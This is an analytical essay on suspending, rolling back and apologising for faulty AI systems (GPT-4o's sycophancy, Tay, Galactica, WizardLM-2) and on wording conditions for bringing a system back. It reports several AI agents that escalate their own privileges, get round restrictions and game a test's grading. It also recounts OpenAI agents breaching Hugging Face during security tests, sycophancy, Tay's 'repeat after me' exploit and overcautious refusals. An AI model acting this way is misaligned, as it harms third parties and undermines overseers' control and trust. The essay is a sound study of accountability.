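### OpenAI's rollback of the April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had something Microsoft had lacked, which was an earlier version that worked. It had updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

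- On Thursday 24 April the company began giving the update to users.
- On Friday 25 April it completed the rollout. It spent the next two days monitoring early use, internal signals and users' feedback.
- By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message, to reduce the harm quickly.
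- On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

Sunday night's change to the instructions could only be a stopgap. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, the update had changed GPT-4o's weights as well as its system prompt, so the revised instructions had to counteract a tendency that training had put into the model.

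OpenAI could restore the previous weights because training an update produces a new set and leaves the old one intact. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o since putting it into ChatGPT in May 2024. It had run the previous version for about a month with an enormous number of users, so it knew roughly how that version behaved in public.

The quality of the earlier version is debatable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times. They report that the company rolled back the faulty update, called HH, to a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding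 than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, described the restored version as more balanced. That may well be true, since GG could be less sycophantic than HH and still be too sycophantic. A rollback restores an entire earlier version, so a developer that goes back far enough to remove every bad change also loses good ones.

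OpenAI missed the fault partly because none of the tests an update had to pass measured sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledged can favour agreeable answers. This made the A/B test weaker evidence than it seemed, because a model trained to please users will tend to do well in a test of whether they are pleased. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

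The employees who tried the model by hand did better. OpenAI wrote that some of them thought it felt "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a less flattering account. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. In both accounts OpenAI had a warning, but it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

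The rollback changed ChatGPT's later answers, but not what people had already done because of earlier ones. OpenAI said the faulty model's behaviour included fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. If it had encouraged a user to resign from a job, the rollback would not have restored that job.

Nobody has established how much harm of this kind the update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. They do not tie these cases to the April update, which was in use for only a few days, but the cases do show how serious the effects of an overly agreeable chatbot might be. The restored version was also sycophantic, so the rollback may have reduced the danger without ending it.

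Replacing the model also leaves the rest of the product unchanged. ChatGPT can remember details from a user's earlier conversations, and OpenAI had seen cases where this memory made the sycophancy worse. The company did not mention clearing anything stored while the faulty version was running. Restoring the old weights does not fix the process that approved the new ones either, so OpenAI separately promised to test updates for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users seemed happy.

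### The argument for suspending when in doubt

The idea that a developer should suspend a system when in doubt, because a suspension can be reversed, has four premises:

1. A developer in doubt can make either of two mistakes, suspending a safe system or running an unsafe one.
2. Suspending a safe system does no lasting damage, because the developer can lift the suspension.
3. Running an unsafe system may do damage that nobody can undo.
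4. When the evidence does not settle the matter, it is better to risk the mistake that can be corrected.

Screenshots of Tay and the advice people took from GPT-4o support the claim about lasting damage, although many faults do no such damage. The preference for correctable mistakes is close to Hofbauer's idea of prudence. This preference is reasonable when precautions are easy to take, but developers always have some doubt, so doubt alone would not justify a burdensome precaution.

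The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a needless suspension does no lasting damage, because the developer can switch the system back on. But being able to end a suspension does not mean being able to end it without loss, and the loss can take several forms.

A suspension may never end. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, three days after launch, because of an outcry over its false and sometimes offensive answers. Meta said it had "paused the demo for now" (Vice, *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*). A year later Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, was still getting requests for the model, but she told VentureBeat that Meta had used its lessons in the next generation (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023). Meta had moved on to a family of models called Llama.

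A suspension with an end date may not end on that date. In June 2020 Amazon stopped police from using its facial recognition software for one year, which was a restriction rather than a suspension because it applied only to police. In May 2021 the company extended the ban "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021).

Bergen helps explain why temporary measures last. He borrows from economics the idea that a course of action can become locked in as it gets harder to change, and uses it to explain why the United States stayed committed to burying nuclear waste. A decision to suspend a product could become locked in the same way. While the product is offline, its engineers join other projects and its budget goes to a successor. Anyone who proposes bringing it back also risks being blamed if it fails again, while nobody gets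 blamed for leaving it off.

Permanently suspending a system is a serious loss only if the system was safe, but even a small chance of permanence can change the decision to suspend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 10% chance that its system is unsafe, in which case running it would do 1,000 units of lasting harm. If the system is safe, users would lose 20 units of benefit during a short suspension. The expected loss is then 100 units from running the system and 18 from suspending it, so the developer should suspend. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the suspension becomes permanent, and that users would lose a further 2,000 units if a safe system never returned. The expected loss from suspending rises to 108 units, so the developer should keep the system running.

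Users may also leave during a suspension and not come back. Two weeks after Meta took down Galactica, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also generated false information but had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Galactica probably would not have attracted those users, since Pineau said Meta had never meant it to be a product, but a suspended system falls behind as its competitors improve.

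Companies worry about losing users to competitors. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is evidence that OpenAI feared losing users, not that they left, and it concerned a change of model rather than a suspension. The argument against suspension also depends on where users go. Only the company loses if they switch to a safer product, but if they switch to one with the same fault and weaker safeguards, the suspension has moved the harm instead of preventing it.

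A suspension also interrupts work that depends on the service. Restoring the service on Wednesday does not help someone who needed it for a deadline on Tuesday. Stopping an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using other software, can also leave a task half done. If the agent is moving a company's records to a new database, the company may end up with two incomplete sets.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, had a similar problem in July 2026, caused by safeguards rather than a suspension. The company was investigating an attack on its systems and asked commercial AI models to analyse records of the attacker's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights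 anyone can download, on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company advised others to have such a model ready before an emergency.

Developers can make suspensions less disruptive by offering a fallback, letting tasks in progress finish and keeping a team assigned to the repair. Suspending a system on mere doubt is easiest to justify when they have done these things and the harm they fear would last, and hard to justify when the harm is minor and nobody has planned for the system's return.

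### Published weights

Hugging Face could rely on GLM-5.2 because nobody could take it away. For the same reason, a developer who regrets publishing a model's weights cannot suspend the model.

Microsoft could not fully withdraw WizardLM-2, a language model its researchers released in April 2024 and deleted a few hours later. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required check, toxicity testing, and was completing it quickly. Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that it could effectively never be removed. OctoAI, a hosting company, had put the model online at almost the same time as Microsoft was withdrawing it. It was still offering the model to customers when it published its own test results in *Toxicity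 test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

Withdrawing the official copy of a model removes the most obvious place to get it and shows people that something may be wrong with it. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and people who want the faulty version for its faults have reason to keep it.

Limiting who may download the weights does not reliably solve the problem either. Meta made researchers fill in a form to get Llama in February 2023, but within about a week someone had posted a download link on 4chan, according to VentureBeat. With Galactica, Meta had suspended only the demo, and it said in the same statement that its models were still available.

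Bergen objects that burying nuclear waste only contains a danger that it would be better to eliminate. A developer can neither contain nor eliminate the danger from a model once it has published the weights, so it has to decide before publication. The sensible order is to offer the model first as a service the developer can switch off, and to publish the weights only after seeing how people use and abuse it. This delays outside researchers somewhat, and it cannot reveal every abuse, because people who hold the weights can alter the model in ways a hosted service would not allow.

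None of this shows that WizardLM-2 did much harm. The team had skipped a test rather than failed one. Publishing a model's weights can be harmless even though it is irreversible, because the danger depends mainly on what the model can do.

### Agents that have already acted

A developer can usually stop its own agents, but it may have no control over the systems where they have already acted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests of their cybersecurity skills. They gained access to internal data and credentials. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and a user's account at a third service.

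Hugging Face could repair much of the damage by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and data on its platform. But replacing a stolen password does not undo whatever someone did with it, and deleting a copied file does not prove that no other copy exists. A large part of the work was also finding out what had happened, which required analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whether the agents had reached customers' data.

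Agents can also leave things behind that remain after they are stopped. In a separate test on 19 July, another OpenAI model found access material left over from earlier agents' activity, this time inside OpenAI's own systems, and used it to give itself new privileges.

Much of the harm fell on people who had not chosen to take part. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens, which are passwords for software. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences. Such compensation can help a victim and make the next attack harder, but it does not undo the theft of information. In August, while OpenAI was still pausing some of its work on models, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed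 the company.

OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The company later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a laboratory that halted a test at every alert might finish very few. But an internal test is close to the ideal case for suspending when in doubt. No customers depended on this one, and OpenAI could have run it again the next day if the alert had been false.

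## The apology: what was owed, and to whom

Switching Tay off stopped the insults but did nothing for the people who had already read them. Microsoft could still apologise to them, and Peter Lee's post of 25 March 2016 opened with an apology. How good that apology was depends on what an apology has to contain and whom Microsoft had wronged.

### Apologies, excuses and regret

The word "apology" comes from the Greek *apologia*, a speech of defence. *The Philosophy of Saying Sorry* (The Philosopher, 2010) gives Socrates' *Apology* as an example of this older sense. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) defines an apology in the modern sense as a statement that acknowledges both responsibility and regret for a violation of trust.

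Someone who makes an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it, while someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. A person can also express regret without conceding either point, as most people do at funerals. Microsoft could have excused Tay's posts by blaming trolls, justified them as the price of useful research, or merely regretted that people were upset. One of the main questions in *Mea Culpa*, Tavuchis's (1991) sociology of apology, is how apologies differ from excuses and justifications.

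The philosopher Nick Smith sets a much higher standard in *Apologies as Remedies, Apologies as Weapons* (2017), which lists 13 benchmarks for a "categorical apology". Among other things, the offender agrees with the victim on a detailed record of what happened, accepts blame, names each harm and the moral principle behind it, speaks to the victim directly, reforms, and makes redress. Naming each harm matters because people sometimes apologise for the wrong one. Smith's example is a Canadian bishop charged with sexual assault, who apparently apologised for breaking a vow of chastity. Smith also prefers "I was wrong" to "I am sorry", because people can be sorry about things they had nothing to do with.

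Hardly any company would meet all 13 benchmarks. Smith treats them as an ideal and warns against thinking of apologies as all or nothing. Groups often offer what Smith calls a value-declaring apology, a weaker form in which they announce or renew their commitment to a principle without accepting blame for breaking it. This may satisfy people who mainly want to know that the wrong will not happen again, though Smith thinks it will often feel hollow.

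### What people respond to

Psychologists have studied what makes an apology work. Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016), in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, tested six components: an expression of regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, a declaration of repentance, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness.

*The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (Ohio State University, 2016) describes two experiments. Participants in both imagined they were hiring for an accounting department and that an applicant had once filed a tax return understating a client's income. In the first experiment, 333 adults learned only which components the applicant's apology contained. In the second, 422 students read an actual apology. Both groups rated how effective, credible and adequate the apology was on a scale from 1 to 5.

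Apologies with more components were more effective. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most to participants, followed by offering repair. Regret, explanation and repentance roughly tied for third, and a request for forgiveness mattered least. Participants found apologies less convincing when the applicant had misfiled the tax return on purpose than when the applicant had not known the tax rules, but the ranking of the components was the same in both cases.

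Kim and colleagues used a similar story twelve years earlier to ask whether the applicant should apologise at all. In their first experiment, 200 students each watched one of four videotaped interviews. The recruiter accused the applicant either of not knowing the tax rules (a failure of competence) or of deliberately breaking them (a failure of integrity), and the applicant either apologised or denied the accusation. In the second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The table gives their average willingness to hire the applicant, on a scale from 1 to 7.

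| Accusation | What participants knew | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Accusation only | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Integrity | Accusation only | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Competence | Found guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Integrity | Found guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Competence | Found innocent | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Integrity | Found innocent | 4.38 | 5.67 |

While the facts were in doubt, apologising helped an applicant accused of incompetence and hurt one accused of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people judge character. People accept that anyone competent can make a mistake, so admitting one does little harm, but they assume that only a dishonest person acts dishonestly, so admitting to a single dishonest act is very damaging.

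After an official finding of guilt, apology was the better choice for getting hired in both cases. On most other measures, though, guilty applicants who had lied about a deliberate violation did about as well as those who had confessed. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and suggest that managers reward honesty more.

In a pilot study, an apology only partly repaired trust. Willingness to hire fell from 5.28 to 3.26 when students heard the accusation of incompetence. It was 4.56 after an apology, a recovery of about two thirds of the loss if the two groups of students are comparable.

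The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* describes a 2011 study led by David De Cremer in which people who imagined receiving an apology behaved more trustingly than people who actually received one. Lewicki's participants all imagined the apologies they rated, so they may have overrated every component, though their ranking of the components could still be right.

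Companies may also differ from job applicants. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, compared what an organisation could say after an ethical failure. People found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal to take the blame, and that credibility helped restore trust. But the researchers called an apology a "double-edged sword" because it also had a disadvantage that the alternatives did not.

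The bigger problem with applying any of this to Tay is that the participants played a manager whom the fictional applicant had never wronged. They were much more like a Microsoft customer deciding whether to try the company's next chatbot than like someone Tay had insulted. The experiments are therefore decent evidence about how a company wins back business, but poor evidence about what it owes its victims. The applicants who lied yet did no worse than honest ones show that what wins back business can be very different from what victims are owed.

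### Microsoft's two statements

eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* (2016) presented Microsoft's press statement of 24 March alongside Lee's post. The statement was an excuse, in which Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". That sentence began with "Unfortunately", which was its only hint of regret.

Lee seems to have reworked this sentence for his post the next day. The "effort" became an "attack" and "some users" became "a subset of people", who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" instead of abusing its commenting skills. The new wording is harder on the users, but also on Microsoft, because a vulnerability is a fault in the product.

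Lee also added what the press statement had lacked, and the six components make it easy to check how much. *Apologies and Their Effectiveness in Repairing Trust* (Lewicki, 2020) applies them to real apologies too, such as one by the commissioner of the National Football League.

Lee expressed regret clearly in the second sentence of the post, writing that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for the tweets. The rest of that sentence, about the tweets not representing "who we are or what we stand for", is closer to a value-declaring apology, since a company can say it about anybody's tweets.

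The explanation is the weakest part of the apology. Lee admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but didn't say what the oversight was. Tay was already offline, and instructions for using "repeat after me" had been on 4chan for two days, so Microsoft had less reason than usual to keep the flaw secret while it worked on a repair.

Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Despite the word "full", Lee accepted responsibility only for a failure of foresight. He did not say that the company had been wrong to release Tay on Twitter or to let it post without anyone checking.

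**Repentance.** Lee promised to do "everything possible to limit technical exploits" and to enter public forums "with great caution". He also warned that Microsoft could not predict every misuse. The warning weakened the promise, but it was honest, and a promise that no chatbot would ever offend anyone again would have been worthless.

Microsoft was "hard at work" fixing the vulnerability, which would repair Tay, its own product, but Lee offered nothing to the people Tay had insulted.

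Lee did not ask for forgiveness, and was probably right not to. Lewicki advises people to drop that component of an apology first, and the request would have sounded presumptuous in a company blog post about Holocaust denial.

By this count, Lee's post contains five of the six components, at least in some form, including the one that people value most. It does much worse against Smith's benchmarks, mainly because Lee did not say to whom Microsoft was apologising. Tay had insulted Zoe Quinn, and the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) reports that it also called for Black people to be put in concentration camps, supported a genocide of Mexicans and called the Holocaust "made up". Lee mentioned none of the people concerned and addressed the post to readers in general, opening with "As many of you know by now".

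Microsoft could have apologised to Black, Jewish and Mexican people, and to women, without quoting any tweets. It may have worried that naming the groups would repeat the insults or leave somebody out, but an incomplete list is better than none. For Quinn, a private letter would have been kinder, because naming a target of online harassment in a widely read post could have brought more harassment.

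It is less clear that Lee should have left out the attack. He could blame the attackers and still take responsibility, just as a bank that forgets to lock its vault is at fault along with the thieves. Smith allows offenders to mention other causes if they still accept blame. But mentioning them may not be good tactics. *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006) showed 189 students the same kind of interview and compared applicants who took all the blame with applicants who apologised but pointed to outside causes. Taking all the blame restored more trust after a failure of competence, while pointing to outside causes restored more after a failure of integrity. If Tay was a failure of competence, as the word "oversight" suggests, Lee would have done better to mention the attackers less.

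### Should Microsoft have seen it coming?

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that developers have extra duties when they release "learning software", which changes its own program in response to its interactions. Because nobody can be confident how such software will behave after release, developers should expect surprises, even if they can't say what those will be, and limit the danger beforehand. Adapting an old legal maxim, they conclude that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". In their view, Microsoft failed in this duty, and switching Tay off afterwards was "reactive, not proactive".

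If Miller and colleagues are right, Lee apologised for the wrong thing. In their view, Microsoft's fault was to release a system it knew it could not predict, and its failure to predict one particular attack was only a consequence. Lee's statement that the company could not foresee all misuse would then count against Microsoft. Lee used it to argue for public trials, but Miller and colleagues argue that it shows such trials need much stricter controls.

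They anticipate the defence that Microsoft shut Tay down quickly, but argue that it is unclear how closely the company was watching, or whether it reacted to the tweets or to the public outcry. They consider human monitoring during the first 24 hours a minimum, and claim that it would have kept all the offensive posts from the public. That would be true only if staff had read each post before it appeared. This was impossible at 100 tweets a minute, but Microsoft did not have to let the bot post that fast.

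They also want developers to control what such software learns from, test it longer than ordinary software and be open about what they do not know. They want the law to protect the public better. They suggest something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people, and write that such a board would probably have objected to Tay because its responses were unpredictable.

Part of their argument assumes that Tay was learning from its users, which Microsoft never confirmed in enough detail to settle. But this doubt does not help Microsoft much. If Tay was simply repeating what users told it to repeat, its behaviour was predictable, and the company had even less excuse for failing to foresee it.

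The best reply is that the objection asks for too much. Every new product that talks to the public will do something its makers did not expect. A developer with a duty to expect surprises would not know what to guard against, and the duty could forbid almost any launch. A sensible duty would depend on how bad the surprises might be. Tay could insult people but could not crash a car, and it may be reasonable to test a product with that level of risk, release it, and switch it off if it goes wrong. Volunteers in a controlled study would also be unlikely to attack a chatbot as inventively as 4chan did.

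*TayTweets with Trolls*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, says the abuse "now seems unsurprising". That judgment benefits from hindsight, but the reason given for it is Twitter's recent struggles with abuse, which Microsoft could have read about before the launch.

This reply is a better defense of public trials in general than of the one Microsoft held. The company did not need to foresee "repeat after me" to know that some Twitter users would try to make a chatbot say vile things. It could have prepared by launching to fewer people, slowing the bot down or keeping its replies private at first. Microsoft therefore owed an apology for how it launched Tay, but Lee apologized only for missing the attack.

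How a failure is described also affects how much people will forgive. Lee called Tay's failure an "oversight", which is a failure of competence. Miller and colleagues call the release "reckless", which is closer to an accusation about integrity. Kim and colleagues point out that the misfiled tax return was the same in all their interviews and only the description changed, so a company has good reason to describe its failure as a mistake before someone else calls it something worse.

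### Four later apologies

Other developers have since had to write similar statements. According to the technology site Input, the South Korean company Scatter Lab apologised in January 2021 after its chatbot Lee Luda produced hate speech. Google apologised in February 2024 after pausing the Gemini app's generation of images of people (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). In May 2025, OpenAI published its account of an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. Anthropic issued the most recent statement, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the day it switched off two models under that directive.

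| Developer | What it apologised for | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter Lab, January 2021 | "Discriminatory remarks against minorities" | Upgrades so that hate speech would not recur |
| Google, February 2024 | A feature that "didn't work well" | Significant improvement and extensive testing before the feature returned |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | A decision to launch, which it called "the wrong call" | To let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates |
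| Anthropic, June 2026 | "Disruption to our customers" | To restore access as soon as possible |

Scatter Lab's apology came closest to Lee's wording, and added that the remarks did not reflect the company's thinking. Unlike Lee, Scatter Lab said whom the remarks were against.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who signed Google's apology, conceded that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive" but apologized only for the feature not working well. His explanation was much better than Lee's. Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Like Lee, Raghavan would not promise that it could never happen again.

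OpenAI did not use the word "sorry", but it accepted more blame than the others. It identified the decision, explained the reasons for it, and said it was wrong. It also admitted "communication errors" in not announcing the update in advance and publishing too little about what had changed. Smith would probably prefer this to a warmer statement that admitted less.

By contrast, Anthropic used the word "apologize" but admitted no fault, because it thought the order was a mistake. It wrote that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by "hundreds of millions of people". By Kim and colleagues' definition, this is an expression of regret, not an apology. A fuller apology would have been insincere, because Anthropic did not believe it had done anything wrong.

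### Two debts

Anthropic and Microsoft were also apologising to different people. A developer that suspends a system can owe something to the people the system harmed and something else to the people who can no longer use it. Microsoft's obligations were almost entirely to the people Tay had harmed, because Tay was a day old and nobody relied on it. By its own account, Anthropic owed a great deal to users who lost access and nothing to anyone for harm caused by its system.

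If a developer is at fault for harm its system caused, it owes the people harmed the things on Smith's list, such as admitting blame, naming the harm and making redress. It can also owe something to people who lose a system they relied on, even if it did nothing wrong. Smith makes a similar point about politicians, who may have a duty to fix a problem they did not cause because fixing problems is their job. Customers who have lost a service need to know what has stopped working, why, roughly for how long, and what they can use in the meantime, and they have little use for remorse.

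An apology sometimes has to cover both a model's bad advice and any inconvenience to the same users from withdrawing it. The users GPT-4o flattered were OpenAI's own customers, and some of them had presumably enjoyed it. OpenAI wrote that with so many people depending on one system for guidance, it had a responsibility to adjust.

When the customers and the people harmed are different groups, what they are owed can conflict. Customers want to hear that the system will be back soon, which is what the people it abused least want to hear. A developer can reduce the conflict by writing to each group separately. If it publishes only one text, it should address the harm before the product's return. Lee mentioned bringing Tay back in the sentence right after the apology, before accepting any responsibility, although hardly anyone was waiting for its return.

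### The condition for Tay's return as a promise of reform

That sentence can also be read more favourably. Lee said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent". A re-release condition like this, which states what must be true before a suspended system returns, could be the apology's promise of reform. People could later judge whether Microsoft had meant it.

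A company's apology needs a test like this because nobody can inspect a company's feelings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* describes the view that people should measure the sincerity of a group's apology by what follows from it, such as changed practices or compensation. Reform is also one of Smith's benchmarks. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) offers a psychological reason, arguing that apologies, compensation and structural change restore trust by persuading victims that the cause is unlikely to recur. A re-release condition suits this purpose because the company states it publicly when it apologizes, and because each week the product stays offline costs the company more than another expression of regret would.

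The main argument against this reading is that a company can keep such a promise by doing nothing, so the condition tests its sincerity only if it wants to relaunch. Microsoft never broke its word, because it never deliberately brought Tay back. But it may simply have lost interest in Tay, and its inaction is no evidence that it became better at anticipating malicious users.

A company that does relaunch may also have mixed motives. Better filters protect its reputation and sales, so it would probably install them even if it felt no obligation. Smith accepts that an offender may benefit from an apology as long as this is not the main purpose, but outsiders can seldom tell what the main purpose was. A company may also fail to meet its condition because the problem proved too hard, which would not make the original promise insincere. The accidental burst of tweets on 30 March, for example,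 showed that Microsoft had been careless only five days after promising great caution, but it hardly showed that Lee had been lying.

A condition on the product's return also does nothing for the people already harmed. Quinn would have gained little from a better-behaved Tay. If readers treat the condition as all a company owes, the company can meet its obligation just by improving its own product.

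On balance, Lee's condition for Tay's return is worth treating as a promise of reform only, with redress as a separate matter. Staying offline is better evidence of a company's sincerity when it is under strong pressure to return than when, as with Tay, it has little reason to come back. The promise should also cover more than one product. As worded, Lee's condition would have let Microsoft release another chatbot with the same weaknesses under a different name, and the new name would have made no difference to the people Tay had insulted.

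## How to state a condition for bringing a system back

A promise of reform is of little use unless people can tell later whether the company kept it. Peter Lee said Microsoft would look to bring Tay back "only when we are confident we can better ...". That wording makes it almost impossible to tell whether the company met its condition.

Outsiders cannot observe whether Microsoft is "confident," and confidence is not very good evidence for the company either that a system is ready. Microsoft had already used roughly this test when it launched Tay after the team "got comfortable" with it, and Tay failed on its first day.

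Microsoft's condition for bringing Tay back was that it could "better" anticipate malicious users, but it didn't specify how much better. Because Microsoft had overlooked one attack, deleting the "repeat after me" command would have met the condition, as would a year of hard work.

Microsoft's condition, to "anticipate malicious intent", was about attackers, but people had objected to what Tay posted. Nobody seems to have been attacking the bot when it produced the line about Taylor Swift, or when it flooded its followers' feeds on 30 March. Microsoft could have fully met its condition and still released a bot that did both.

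Microsoft's condition for bringing Tay back also lacks a measure, a date, an outside judge and any promise to report. A promise to report would have been the easiest to add, and its absence did the most damage, because the public cannot know whether Microsoft tested a repaired Tay and found it inadequate or never tried.

### The case for a vague condition

Lee was writing two days after the launch, and there are two decent arguments for what he did.

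People can game a published test. If Microsoft had announced that Tay would return once it rejected a list of 500 slurs, engineers could have passed the test by blocking only those words, and trolls could then have evaded the block by misspelling them. AI models can now do some of the gaming themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of its agents' attack that July, describes agents studying the published paper and code for the test they were taking to work out how OpenAI would grade it.

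But the same case suggests a remedy. OpenAI's own grading differed from the published version, so the agents' extra efforts did not improve their scores, although they did prolong the attack. A developer can publish the standard (what counts as a failure, and how many failures it will accept in a given number of trials) and keep the test questions secret, as school examiners do.

The other argument for a vague condition is that Microsoft was still studying the cause. A precise condition based on a wrong diagnosis could be worse than a vague one, because the company would repair the wrong thing and feel entitled to relaunch. I think this justified a vague condition on 25 March but no longer did by May. Lee could have said that Microsoft did not yet know enough to set a proper condition and would publish one by the end of April.

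### Five kinds of condition

A company could word a condition for Tay's return in at least five ways:

1. The developer's confidence: Tay will return when Microsoft trusts it.
2. Repair of a named defect: Tay will return when it no longer repeats text on command.
3. A measured failure rate: Tay will return when it gets through a set number of trials without an abusive reply.
4. Approval by someone else: Tay will return when an outside panel agrees.
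5. Return in stages: Tay will return to a few invited users, then to more.

A developer can combine them, and usually should, because each proves something different.

A company's confidence shows only that it is willing to take the risk, and a company losing money on an idle product may become confident quickly. Confidence still has some value, since staff can notice things that tests miss. The OpenAI employees who thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt "slightly off" were right about a problem the tests had missed. That is a good reason to let staff block a relaunch when they have doubts, but not to relaunch because they are confident.

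Repair of a named defect is the easiest condition to check. Anyone can type "repeat after me" and see what happens. But passing the check shows only that this fault is gone, and the fault may be a symptom of something else. In early July 2026 OpenAI's agents overloaded a shared internal service during tests. The company's security team closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. OpenAI dates the rebuilding to 8 July, and by that day the agents had found another way to the internet. The staff in charge of the repair had not realised that agents were using the service to message one another, although another team had seen signs of it in late May.

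A developer can strengthen this kind of condition by replaying the original failures. OpenAI did so after an earlier, separate pause, when a model built for very long tasks had got round restrictions during internal use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company turned the failures into new tests, reran a small set of the original situations with new safeguards, and then restored limited access. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. A model behaves somewhat randomly, so it may not repeat a failure when the situation is replayed. Replays also cover only the system in question. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published this account, it connected its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. That attack had come from tests that OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning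 did not cover.

Outside approval shows that someone with less to gain has looked at the evidence. It is worth little if the judge sees only what the developer chooses to show, or can find faults but has no say over the relaunch. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Outside judges can also be too cautious, because they too risk more blame for a relaunch than for a delay. A government acting as judge can impose its own condition, whether or not the developer agrees.

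Returning in stages limits how many people a failure can reach, and it produces evidence from real use. That evidence only shows that the system works for the users admitted so far. The people who tried Tay before its launch evidently did not behave like 4chan's users. Staging also only slows the relaunch unless the developer says beforehand what would stop it from moving to the next stage.

### How many clean trials are enough?

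A measured failure rate looks like the most scientific of the five conditions. Suppose that each of Tay's replies independently has the same probability *p* of being abusive. The probability that *n* replies in a row are clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After a clean run, *p* is probably small, but how small? The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the one for which

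(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e^(−*np*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

The table applies this to Tay, using the roughly 96,000 posts of its first 16 hours as the yardstick.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below about | Abusive posts this still allows in 96,000 |
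|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 960 |
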